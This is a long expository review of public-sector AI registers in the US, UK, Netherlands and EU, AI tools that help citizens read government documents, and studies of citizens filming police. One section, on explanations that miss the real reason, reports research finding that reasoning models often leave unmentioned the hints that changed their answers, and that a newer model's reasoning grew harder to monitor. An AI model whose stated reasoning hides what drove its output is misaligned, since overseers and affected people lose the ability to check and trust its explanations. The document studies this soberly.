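Reporters, lawyers and public inquiries spent years working out how Robodebt and SyRI operated. Some governments now require public bodies to publish basic facts about their AI systems before anyone complains. These facts usually go in a register, also called an inventory, which is a public list with one entry for each system. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened two of the first registers in 2020.

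Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. The registers shared basic descriptions, but they rarely had fields for how people could appeal, what could go wrong, which law allowed the system or whether an outsider had evaluated it. Das and Guha also cite a survey of 36 countries by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Governments in 35 used AI in at least one area, but only three required agencies to list their uses, and ten more had voluntary lists.

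### The American inventory

President Trump ordered federal agencies to list their AI uses at the end of his first term, and Congress put the duty into law in 2022. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the White House, sets the questions agencies must answer and publishes their lists in a combined file. The 2025 edition, which OMB updated in April 2026, has 3,611 entries, and Caputo notes that agencies classed 445 of them as "high-impact." A use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems, monitor them, train the staff who use them and offer a way to appeal. They had until April 3, 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the systems.

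The federal AI inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report common commercial products in bulk unless a use is high-impact. In the separate file for these products, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, but OMB did not ask what data agencies gave Copilot or who checked its output.

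The total is a poor measure of how fast government AI is growing. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* and GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) describe the same file, but GovExec puts the increase at 105 percent because it starts from 1,757 uses in 2024 instead of the final figure of 2,133. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, which the agency attributed to a change in reporting.

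Early checks found that roughly half or more of agencies had not published their required AI inventories. The Government Accountability Office later found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it reviewed. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) tracked individual systems from one edition to the next. The work was laborious because entries have no permanent number, but the researchers matched 1,332 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories.

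In 2024, agencies classed 272 of the matched uses as affecting rights or safety. By 2025 they no longer counted 44 of these as high-impact, so they did not have to report on impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for them. Agencies must give a written reason if they presume that a use is high-impact and then decide that it is not. The Justice Department gave the same sentence as its reason for all 32 of its uses in this group. An agency that moves a use straight to "not high-impact" does not have to give a reason, and agencies gave none for 18 of the 28 they moved that way.

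Some of these decisions may be correct, but agencies do not apply the test consistently. PATTERN, a tool that estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending, appears twice in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons did not. According to the law website Just Security, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) appears to have exempted many tools in an earlier inventory because a person reviewed their output. In January 2026, FedScoop reported that DHS had exempted Palantir's deportation tool, ELITE.

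Reclassifying systems can also make an agency look more careful. In a hypothetical example, an agency has 100 high-impact systems, of which 60 meet the requirements. If it decides that 30 of the other 40 are not high-impact, its compliance rate rises from 60 to 86 percent, although no system has changed.

The April deadline produced some answers. The Department of Veterans Affairs had left many risk questions blank. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, it then answered them for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The combined file that Das and colleagues studied still has the blanks. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that when DHS updated its own list in July, it downgraded an identity-checking tool for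 travelers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier description of the safeguards.

### Reading one entry

The Hurricane Score has one of the fuller entries in the American inventory. From 2019, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used it on people in a program that lets immigrants live in the country under supervision, sometimes with electronic tracking, while their cases are pending. Nearly 200,000 people were in the program in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). A model scored participants' risk of absconding from 1 to 5, and officers could consider the score when deciding how closely to supervise them.

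DHS has a record of the system in its *AI Use Case Inventory*, where it gives the score's purpose and start date and explains that it trained the model on closed cases from the same program. The department does not mention whether ICE keeps each person's score or the version of the model that produced it. Caputo's proposed dossier for government AI would document both.

Anyone can read the inventory entry online. But DHS does not tell the participant or her lawyer her score, according to a Tech Policy Press analysis of the inventory.

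*Can one understand it?* A reader can learn what the score is for, but not how much each factor counts or how often the score is wrong. Fortune got more from a letter by Eric Hysen, then the department's chief information officer, who named some factors, such as past violations and time in the program. The entry has also changed. Das and colleagues compared the two editions:

| | 2024 entry | 2025 entry |
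|---|---|---|
| Risks | False positives and bias | False positives |
| Country of origin | Among the demographic variables | Not listed |
| Contesting a result | An established process | No appeal possible |

DHS did not explain these changes. It may have removed country of origin from the model or only from the description.

*Can one act on it?* DHS chose a standard answer saying that law, operational limits or government-wide guidance rules out an appeal, but did not specify which. It reported an independent review, but its own chief AI officer carried out that review. In July 2026 it listed the score as retired. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that the score had not worked as ICE intended. If she is right, officers spent up to seven years consulting a faulty score that the people being scored never saw.

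### Britain and the Netherlands

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, introduced in 2021, is a template for describing a tool, its data, its risks and how staff use it. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact with the public directly. The government made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024. That November the *Guardian* reported that no department had registered a tool since the standard became mandatory. By January 2025 there were 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The National Audit Office had counted 74 AI uses across government in a 2023 survey, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the standard does not cover every internal tool.

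In December 2024 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, used a freedom of information request to obtain an internal analysis that was not in the register. It showed that a model that helped to detect fraud in claims for benefit advances selected people unevenly by age, disability and nationality, among other characteristics.

The Dutch government opened its national algorithm register in December 2022, after the childcare benefits affair, but did not at first require agencies to use it. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked public bodies which AI systems they had. Seventy of them reported 433 systems, about 5 percent of which were in the register. The auditors could calculate that share only because they had collected their list of systems separately from the register.

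A register entry can also leave out a system's problems. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) used a municipal register as the starting point for mapping systems with participants. According to Das and colleagues, the mapping brought up issues that were missing from the register entry, such as wrongful denials of benefits.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 creates a public database of high-risk systems, which include those that assess whether people qualify for public benefits. If Ana lived in the EU, the company that supplied her agency's model would have to register it and briefly describe its data and logic. The agency would have to register its own use and summarize its assessment of the effects on people's rights. A supplier may decide that a system on the high-risk list is harmless, for instance because it performs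 only a narrow procedural task, unless the system profiles people.

Police, migration, asylum and border systems go into a section of the database that only the European Commission and national regulators can read. A European version of the Hurricane Score would probably go there, so regulators could check it, but a journalist could not discover from the database that it existed.

The act also gives people a right to an explanation when an agency or company uses a high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects them. Ana could ask what part the model played and what the main elements of the decision were. A good answer would mention the mismatched address, which she needs to know about for her appeal. National or EU law can limit this right, and the act does not set out how detailed an answer must be.

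Nobody can yet audit compliance with the EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, because an amending law postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, 2026). The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk category, so it probably has little practical effect until then.

### New York's hiring law

New York City has enforced its law on software that screens job applicants since July 2023, so researchers have had longer to study it. Employers must have an outside auditor compare how often the software selects people of different sexes and races, publish a summary and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices.

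The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own software does. An employer with no published audit may use no such software, may have decided that the law does not cover it, or may be ignoring the law, so the researchers could not tell how many of these employers were breaking it.

New York City relied mostly on complaints to enforce its law on hiring software, and received two in the first two years. Rejected applicants can hardly complain about software they do not know about. In a 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller re-examined 32 companies the city had already checked and found at least 17 possible problems, where the city had found one.

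Federal job applicants may get less information than applicants in New York. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI used to help evaluate applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). An agency that follows this advice does not have to report an appeal process.

### When objections become the agency's data

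Some agencies consult the public as well as publishing information. Pandey and Saxena found that official records of public input tend to leave out demands not to use a system at all. They call this a "legibility trap," in which consultation meant to constrain the agency instead supplies it with data and with proof that it listened.

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a tool since 2016 to score families for the risk of child maltreatment. The county reported in a public document that it held six meetings about the project, and its evaluation listed the participants as staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. The documents list no families scored by the tool as participants, and the discussion they record was about whether the tool would collect or share new data. Researchers who spoke to affected families had heard the more basic objection that the tool treats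 poverty as a sign of bad parenting. The county's documents do not record this objection as something to accept or reject.

Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without the city council's approval. When the council voted on the contract in 2020, the activist Tawana Petty objected that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract, but her objection is on the record, unlike the one in Allegheny. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council reduced her objection to one preference among several about how to fight crime. Their evidence is a radio station's report of the meeting, and the council members may have understood Petty and disagreed with her.

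Oakland gave residents more control. The city may not acquire surveillance technology until its Privacy Advisory Commission has reviewed it and the council has found that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions behind this:

- The law provided for a binding refusal before any consultation began.
- The commission was independent of the police.
- The city had to justify the technology, so residents did not have to prove it harmful.
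- The police had to report on its use every year.

Residents won these rules by organizing against a surveillance center at the port. But a 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had withheld documents the commission had requested. The commission's nine members were volunteers with no full-time staff to pursue the matter.

Because Pandey and Saxena studied documents, they cannot show whether officials changed a system after hearing an objection that nobody wrote down. They found missing objections by comparing official papers with what residents said elsewhere, which requires judgment, and they included only one document by a community group for each city or county. Oakland differs from the other two places in more than its law, so the four conditions are plausible but untested reasons for its success.

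### Trade secrets

An agency that wants to explain its system may lack the information to do so. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) distinguishes opacity caused by a model's complexity from opacity caused by a company withholding its model, data or prompts as trade secrets. Houston's school district faced the second kind when it used a software company's scores in deciding which teachers to dismiss. The company kept its formulas secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check a score. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

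Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman (2018) sent 42 public records requests to agencies in 23 states about six predictive programs. In almost every case they got too little to judge the program. Some agencies and companies claimed trade secrecy too broadly, but the bigger obstacle was that agencies often had no useful records to release. They had not documented what they wanted the program to do, or had not obtained enough information about how the company built it.

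A phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In 2025 the European Court of Justice ruled that existing data protection law entitled her to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a formula alone was not enough. A company that has this information but claims it is a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

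Governments can also make disclosure a condition of buying. The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for American agencies, issued a clause for AI purchases around the start of October 2026. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that people who had commented on it beforehand were relieved to have it but worried about how it would work in practice. Such terms may not cover every deal. Privacy International notes that British officials call their arrangements with AI suppliers "collaborations" rather than "procurement."

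### What a count leaves out

Das and Guha found that separate lists of the same country's AI systems overlapped only partly, so each list probably missed many systems. Researchers can use the overlap to estimate the total. For example, if a register has 100 systems and an independent list has 50, with 10 on both, the register includes a fifth of the independent list. It may therefore include about a fifth of all systems, which would put the total at about 500. That estimate would be too low if both lists tended to include the best-known systems.

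Some uses of AI may leave no records to audit. American agencies need not follow the usual record-keeping rules when staff use AI for "personal convenience," according to *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026). Other uses are well under way before an agency completes its paperwork. Before anyone had approved the privacy assessment for a tool that flags asylum applications, the immigration service had expanded the tool nationwide, according to files released under freedom of information law and reported by Lawfare, a legal website.

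The number of entries also does not show who reads them. Journalists, researchers and advocacy groups do, and officials may use registers to keep track of their own systems. To find out whether registers help the people the systems assess, researchers could check how often appeals, complaints and lawsuits cite an entry. Ana would probably not cite one, because her letter did not mention a model.

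## Evidence on AI as a reader of government for citizens

Few of the people a government system assesses will look up its register entry, and those who do may not understand it. Caputo hopes AI will help them read it, and researchers have tested parts of this idea on ordinary readers, claimants and lawyers.

### The cost of checking

Caputo thinks AI could free government from the capability-accountability trap if the cost of checking an agency grows more slowly than the complexity of its work.

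Suppose an audit of a benefits model costs $2 million, however many claims the model decides. That is $20 a claim for 100,000 claims and $2 a claim for a million. But if the agency replaces the model every month and each version needs a full audit, it will spend $24 million a year, or $24 a claim even if it decides a million claims a year. Caputo accepts that if audit costs rise in step with complexity, his proposals will only add another layer of paperwork.

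He gives several examples of what would be possible if government were easier to understand. An agency proposing a rule would publish a plain explanation and a chatbot that cites the underlying documents. A parent could ask how the rule would affect her child and get help writing an objection. Congressional staff could ask which assumptions produced a cost estimate and how different assumptions would change it. Someone whose claim was refused would learn what evidence was missing and how to appeal.

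Caputo expects AI to help most with routine decisions that follow fairly fixed criteria, such as benefit claims, and less with scientific rules, because it can't settle uncertain evidence. He does not want AI to decide how much privacy people should give up for security, since officials could then pass off a political choice as a technical result.

### The dossier, the trigger and the audit

A chatbot can explain an agency's use of AI only if the agency keeps records of it. Caputo therefore proposes that agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system they rely on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would describe the system's data, its error rates for different groups, every change to it and what its supplier refuses to disclose. It would also list the officials responsible and record whether a person reviews the output.

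The dossier would be part of the record that courts examine, so Ana's lawyer could object that the agency never tested its model on people with irregular hours. But low-stakes systems would need less documentation, and federal agencies already classify similar AI uses inconsistently. An agency could therefore avoid full documentation by understating what its system does.

An agency can change who gets benefits by retraining its model, without changing the written rule. Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger", which would require the agency to give notice and explain the expected effect whenever an update substantially changes the outcomes, the reasons for them or the groups they affect. Suppose Ana's agency retrains its model, which still stops 4 percent of payments, but now mostly because of mismatched addresses instead of missing payslips. Anyone looking only at the overall rate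 would miss the change, but claimants would need different evidence to appeal.

The agency would have to compare each version with the last one it announced. Suppose a rise of one percentage point triggers a notice. If the agency compared each version only with the previous one, five updates that each added 0.9 points would raise the rate from 4 to 8.5 percent without a notice.

Under Caputo's "deference to audit," judges would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had kept its dossier, tested and monitored the system, and had someone independent verify this. A claimant could still win by showing a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests missed. Judges used to defer to agencies for their expertise, and this proposal would make deference depend on the independent check instead.

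This makes the choice of auditor very important. If a court had accepted the Hurricane Score review done by the Department of Homeland Security's own chief AI officer, the score would have been harder to challenge. Caputo wants the Government Accountability Office, inspectors general and possibly a central review office to check agencies' own audits, but these bodies would need more technical staff. These mechanisms are only proposals, so the available evidence concerns his premise that AI makes complicated documents easier to understand.

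### Simplified texts

*JudgmentLens* (2026) surveyed 34 people without legal training who had been through litigation. Half found the judgment in their own case hard to understand, and 31 said they would use an AI tool to read it.

A much larger study tested whether AI helps readers. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) had 4,563 adults each read short texts on a subject they had no training in, such as law, finance or medicine. They randomly assigned people to see the original, a version simplified by Google's Gemini model, or both, then asked them two multiple-choice questions about each text.

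People who read the simplified versions answered 48.2 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 44.3 percent for those who read the originals. Each question had five options, so if everyone who did not know an answer guessed at random, the share who knew it rose only from about 30 to 35 percent. The gain in correct answers was 14.6 percentage points for medical research papers but 3.5 for legal texts. Readers of the simplified versions were also more confident, which would be a problem if a simplification contained a mistake.

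Google's researchers tested their own company's model, but it is now several generations old, and a current one might do better. The bigger limitation is that the texts were short. The researchers kept them short because long texts in a pilot seemed to test whether people could find the answer instead of whether they understood what they read. A citizen reading a 200-page preamble has to find the relevant passage and understand it.

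A 2024 randomized trial used government letters, which are closer to Ana's situation. Its 72 participants did 19 percent better on questions about what to do next when ChatGPT had simplified the letter, though the size of the effect is uncertain with so few people. Simplifying Ana's letter could not have helped her much, because the letter did not give the reason for the decision.

Agencies often use a readability formula to judge their simplified texts. Staff at INPS, Italy's social security institute, rewrote more than 700 texts by hand and raised the average score from 57 to 64, according to the OECD's *Text simplification for citizens with GenAI*. The formula counts letters, words and sentences, so the higher score does not show that claimants understood more.

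### Assistants for the public

GOV.UK Chat, a British government assistant, uses official guidance to answer questions. In a 2023 trial, nearly 70 percent of users found its answers useful. But *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reported that the answers were not accurate enough for an official website and that the system had invented some of them. Users who do not already know the answer to a question are poor judges of whether the reply is right.

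The Government Digital Service has since improved the system, which can now ask for clarification and answers 88 percent of the questions within its scope, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The service launched it fully in the government's app in May 2026. That July, Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reported on tests by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group. The group found the assistant helpful for directing people to the right page but warned that its accuracy may still be limited.

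Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* explains that GOV.UK Chat's wrong answers are often partly correct. They may state a general rule but leave out the exception that matters. For example, an assistant might correctly tell Ana to list everyone who lives with her but not mention a special rule for relatives who stay part of the week. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute gives a reason to expect such errors. Developers train models to do well on average, which makes them worse at rare cases. People with unusual circumstances may therefore get the least reliable answers, although they often need the most help.

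People can also ask a general-purpose chatbot. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models using 22,066 questions and answers written with AI from 2,781 pages of the British government's website. The models' reliability varied too much for people to depend on them. They also rarely declined to answer, although a refusal would at least let people know to look elsewhere.

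Even a perfect model needs the right facts. In *LexPilot* (2026), 16 students each read about real civil cases for two minutes, then described them from memory to a legal assistant. The law students included 86.6 percent of the key facts, and the others included 68.1 percent. Ana, for instance, might leave out her nephew because she does not know that he matters, though a good assistant would ask who else stays in her flat.

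Few people seem to check the advice they get. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied how Reddit users handle legal advice from AI. Only a minority checked it by comparing several models. Some acted on advice because it sounded like a lawyer's and reassured them.

### Searching more than a person could read

Lawyers, auditors and reporters are better able to check what AI finds. US Labor Department attorneys spend more than six months each year comparing the states' unemployment insurance laws. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions based on this work. Two were commercial products, and the third, STARA, came from a research project that involved some of the same researchers.

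| Method | Share of questions right |
|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% |
| STARA, judged by the attorneys' answers | 83% |
| STARA, after corrections to the attorneys' answers | 92% |

Afane and colleagues checked STARA's apparent errors and found that in many cases the attorneys had missed a law, such as self-employment assistance provisions in five states. The researchers did not check the commercial tools' errors this way, so only the 83 percent is comparable with those tools' scores. Even at 92 percent, STARA would get about 130 questions wrong. Unlike a lawyer, a worker with one question may not know how to look up the law STARA cites.

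Reporters have used AI to search records that no newsroom had time to read. In Chicago, Trina Reynolds-Tyler of the Invisible Institute, a journalism organization, trained a program to sort police misconduct files made public after a court fight. It identified 54 complaints from 2011 to 2015 about how officers handled missing-person cases, and these contributed to a series that won a Pulitzer Prize in 2024. In Brazil, federal auditors use a program called Alice to scan procurement notices for signs of irregularities. It is hard to judge from these successes how much such programs miss, because a complaint that the software overlooks usually stays unread.

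Officials can use the same tools to reduce what they publish. In 2025 San Francisco's city attorney used STARA to find the reports that city law requires, and proposed removing or simplifying more than a third of these requirements. Many of the reports were out of date, but officials could also use such a search to find the ones that embarrass them.

### Requests and comments written by AI

AI also makes it easy to produce text that a government has to read. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student, submitted 1,001 comments written by a language model to a federal consultation on Idaho's Medicaid program. They made up more than half of all the comments the agency received, and people who tried to distinguish them from human comments did no better than chance.

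Caputo writes that AI-written comments are already flooding agencies, but he cites a post from January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, and its title is only a question about whether ChatGPT will "break" the comment process. In 2025, the Los Angeles area's air-quality regulator received more than 20,000 emails opposing limits on gas appliances. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that the emails came through a company that sells AI-assisted campaigns, and that some of the supposed senders said they had not written them.

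Caputo suggests verifying that commenters are real people and giving less weight to near-identical comments, while still letting commenters use AI for help. This would work against invented commenters, but not against a company that gets thousands of real people to approve AI-written comments.

Requests for government files are a different problem, because an official has to spend time on each one. Someone with a chatbot could probably draft as many requests in a day as one American agency employee processes in a year. Suppose an office that can process 1,000 requests a year receives its usual 1,000 plus 500 that people wrote only because AI made it easy. At the end of the year, 500 will be waiting, and a new request will take about six months to reach the front of the queue. Government statistics don't count the requests written with AI, so nobody knows whether they explain any of the current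 backlog. AI could also help someone like Ana write her first request.

Agencies can also use AI to answer citizens. *Enhancing Citizen-Government Communication with AI* (2025) describes an experiment with 20 exchanges from a Chinese message board for writing to local leaders. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote both the citizens' messages and the officials' replies, and members of the public judged the results, including how much each reply contributed to their trust in government. Such ratings can't show whether an agency has become more open, because a polite, clear reply may earn trust without giving more information than the original.

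Caputo would also let agencies use AI to group comments by the issue they raise, as long as they disclosed how much weight they gave to each kind of comment. Grouping would help officials see that 5,000 form letters make the same point. But the one commenter who noticed a mistake in the agency's calculations might be grouped with people who simply disliked the rule.

### Explanations that miss the real reason

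Caputo accepts that a model's explanation can give the wrong reason for a decision, as Turpin and colleagues found. Later models that write out their reasoning before they answer have the same fault. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to the questions they gave such models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

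Officials also give reasons they thought of afterward, and psychologists have found that people often can't say what influenced their judgment. But an auditor can run a stored model again, so Caputo suggests testing an explanation against how the system behaves in similar cases. If Ana's letter gives the mismatched address as the reason, the auditor can correct the address and rescore her claim. If the score falls from 0.81 to 0.60, below the threshold of 0.75, the explanation was right. If it falls only to 0.80, the address was not the main reason.

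Changing one detail at a time can still mislead the auditor. Suppose correcting either the address or a gap in Ana's payroll record lowers the score to 0.78, while correcting both lowers it to 0.50. The two problems together caused the refusal, but correcting only one would not have saved her payments. The auditor would have to test combinations, and a computer could quickly test all 820 possible pairs of the forty-one items.

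Caputo hopes that researchers will eventually be able to inspect a model's reasoning directly, so that courts can rely less on paperwork. He calls this speculative, and none of his three legal devices depends on it. The dossier would only have to record what explanations a system can produce and their known limitations.

### Who controls the reader

GOV.UK Chat uses the same language model as Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, according to *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025). So when people in Britain ask it what a rule means, the answer depends on which source pages and instructions the government chose and on how a private company trained the model.

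An assistant can influence people without lying. In an experiment by Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, 2,004 people saw mock search results on four publicly debated topics, some with an AI summary and some without. People who saw a summary reported attitudes closer to the position it took, and this effect was stronger when the summary was at the top of the page. The experiment measured what people said right after reading, so the effect may have faded.

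An agency that uses a chatbot to explain its own proposal could emphasize the benefits and play down the drawbacks. Caputo would require the agency to present credible alternatives with the best arguments for them, and would have outside reviewers check samples of the chatbot's answers. People could also sue if the agency broke these rules.

These safeguards would not cover a commercial chatbot that a citizen chose herself. Abiri argues that companies exercise a kind of public power, without public authorization, when they decide what people can easily find out. He wants binding public rules and a way for people to contest how companies use this power. But a government that could dictate how chatbots describe it would have more control over what people learn. Niu's warning about officials who let software choose what they see also applies to citizens who use it to read their government.

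Comparing two models helps less than it may seem. Suppose each is wrong on 10 questions out of 100. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about one question. If both learned from the same outdated web page, or make similar mistakes for other reasons, both might be wrong on six, and on most of those a citizen would get the same wrong answer from each.

### Records that AI cannot read

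An AI reader depends on what a government has written down and released. It may notice that two published figures conflict, or that a report refers to an appendix nobody can find, and draft a request for what is missing. If the agency does not reply, the AI still has only the published material.

Robodebt shows how much access to documents matters. In early 2017 a chatbot could have explained how averaging produced false debts, but welfare groups and journalists had already done so. It could not have read the unreleased legal advice or the unpublished tribunal rulings, because it lacked the power to demand documents that the Royal Commission later had.

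In Ana's case, a chatbot that had only her letter could list common reasons for stopping payments and explain how to appeal. If it also had her file and the agency's dossier on the model, it could compare the two and might notice that her nephew's address was one of the mismatches the model checks for. The chatbot could not make an agency keep the dossier or give her the file, though a law could require both.

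## Studies of citizens watching officials

People can make their own records of what officials do without waiting for a government to release its files, and they do so more often now that most carry a camera.

### Two proposals

*Sousveillance* (Mann, Nolan and Wellman, 2003) takes its title from the French for "below" and "to watch." The word describes people using recording devices to watch the organizations that observe them. The paper's best-known example is from 1991, when a Los Angeles resident, George Holliday, videotaped police officers beating a driver named Rodney King.

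In 2001 Mann and his students wore cameras and screens into shops and malls in a Canadian city. Before one performance they had secretly filmed shop staff while asking them what the dark domes on the ceilings were. Staff in one shop called them temperature sensors, and a record store owner said they were light fixtures. The performers then went back and played recordings like these to staff on the screens they wore.

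Businesses with the most surveillance cameras, such as casinos and jewelers, objected most to being filmed. Guards objected much less if the person wearing the camera seemed to have no choice about filming. A performer could end an argument by telling an imaginary boss over a headset that people did not want their pictures taken. Mann and colleagues conclude that guards minded the challenge to their authority more than the pictures. But the team did not count reactions, and Mann had invented the equipment and designed the performances himself, so the study is more useful for suggesting ideas than for measuring how guards react.

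David Brin, an American physicist and science fiction writer, made a broader proposal, reciprocal transparency, under which anyone who may observe others must be equally open to observation by them. In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of his book *The Transparent Society* (1998), he imagines two cities with cameras on every lamppost and almost no street crime. In one, only the police see the pictures, while in the other anyone can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. An officer arresting a shoplifter in the second city is careful because strangers may be watching.

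Brin thinks laws cannot stop cameras from getting smaller and cheaper, so the remaining choice is who may use them. He admits that a city where everyone could use them would have problems. Anyone might be able to search a crowd for one face, and he wonders whether people would respond by wearing masks.

### Unequal watchers

In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2008) argues that equal visibility does not make people equal. He gives the example of a police officer who asks to see someone's identification. The officer can then search databases, start a police record or put the person on a watch list. Seeing the officer's identification in return gives the person no comparable power.

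Schneier suggests thinking of power as an exponent that determines how much information is worth. Suppose an officer has an exponent of 2, a citizen has an exponent of 1, and each knows 10 facts about the other. The facts are worth 100 to the officer and 10 to the citizen. If each learns 10 more, all 20 facts are worth 400 to the officer and 20 to the citizen, so an equal exchange widens the gap from 90 to 380.

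In his reply, *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, Brin says secrets are also worth more to the powerful. He adds that citizens can pool their power by joining organizations. An organization with an exponent of 1.8 would get about 220 from the same 20 facts, much closer to the officer's 400. Brin also compares privacy to a restaurant, where diners rarely stare because others would notice. If paper screens separated the tables, he says, people could peep through holes without getting caught.

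Brin's restaurant analogy is weak for policing, because diners can't put each other on a watch list. He is more persuasive about organizations. Boston police arrested Simon Glik in 2007 for filming them, and he sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that he had a constitutional right to film, and the city later paid him $170,000. Brin claims that judges throw out such arrests "every time," but Glik's case took more than four years, and few people have the ACLU's help.

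Schneier and Brin disagree more about openness for ordinary people than for officials. Schneier supports cameras on police and open-government laws, but thinks that forcing ordinary people to be open increases the government's power over them. Brin objects that someone would have to decide who counts as powerful, and that powerful people would influence the decision.

### Cameras that police officers wear

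Body cameras seemed to offer a way to watch the police without relying on passersby. In 2012 and 2013, researchers in the small city of Rialto, California, randomly chose the shifts on which police officers wore them. Officers used force about half as often on the shifts with cameras, and many other departments then bought cameras.

The largest trial found no clear effect of body-worn cameras on police use of force, complaints, arrests or court outcomes. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) randomly assigned 1,189 officers in Washington, D.C., to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without. Officers with cameras uploaded about 663 videos a year each, according to a corrected figure in *Errata on Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019)*, and the others uploaded 14. Officers with cameras reported slightly more uses of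 force (74 more per 1,000 officers a year), but the margin of error runs from about 97 fewer to 245 more.

Yokum and colleagues considered whether body cameras had little effect because phones and street cameras had already changed how officers behaved. But they found no effect at night either, when fewer people are filming. They relied on officers' own reports of force, so they could not tell whether cameras reduced unreported force.

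Barak Ariel and colleagues (2016) combined trials of body cameras in several police forces and found no overall fall in the use of force. Force fell by 37 percent where officers followed the rule to record every encounter, but rose by 71 percent where they decided for themselves when to record. Officers were not randomly assigned to follow the rule, so other differences between them may explain part of this. A 2020 review of 30 body camera studies by Cynthia Lum and colleagues found no consistent effect on force but about 17 percent fewer complaints. People may have had less to complain about, or they may have decided not to complain after learning what the video showed.

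Someone also has to watch the footage, which the police department usually holds. ProPublica looked at 79 killings by American police with body-camera footage from June 2022. A year and a half later, the authorities had released the footage in 33 cases. Chicago kept a patrol-car video of an officer shooting 17-year-old Laquan McDonald secret for 13 months, until a judge ordered its release in a journalist's lawsuit under the state's records law. The video contradicted police accounts that McDonald had moved toward the officers with a knife. Prosecutors charged the officer with murder on the day the city released it.

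Footage is more useful when an independent body can get it. New York's police complaint board reported in 2020 that it could reach a clear finding, whether for or against the officer, in 76 percent of complaints with body-camera footage, compared with 39 percent of those without any video.

The position of the camera also affects how viewers judge an officer. In 2019 Broderick Turner and colleagues showed people similar incidents filmed by body cameras and dashboard cameras. Viewers of the body-camera footage were less likely to think the officer had acted intentionally, partly because they saw less of him.

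### Bystanders with phones

On May 25, 2020, Minneapolis police announced that a man had died after a "medical incident" during an arrest. That night Darnella Frazier, 17, posted her video of an officer, Derek Chauvin, kneeling on George Floyd's neck. The city fired Chauvin the next day, and a jury convicted him of murder in 2021. Officers' body cameras had also recorded the arrest, but Frazier could release her video without anyone's permission.

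Researchers cannot easily run experiments on how bystanders affect police, since they cannot assign strangers to be present at an arrest. Gregory Brown (2016) instead asked front-line officers in Canada, and many said they used less force because someone might film them. They may have said this to seem careful, or equally to blame cameras for making their work harder.

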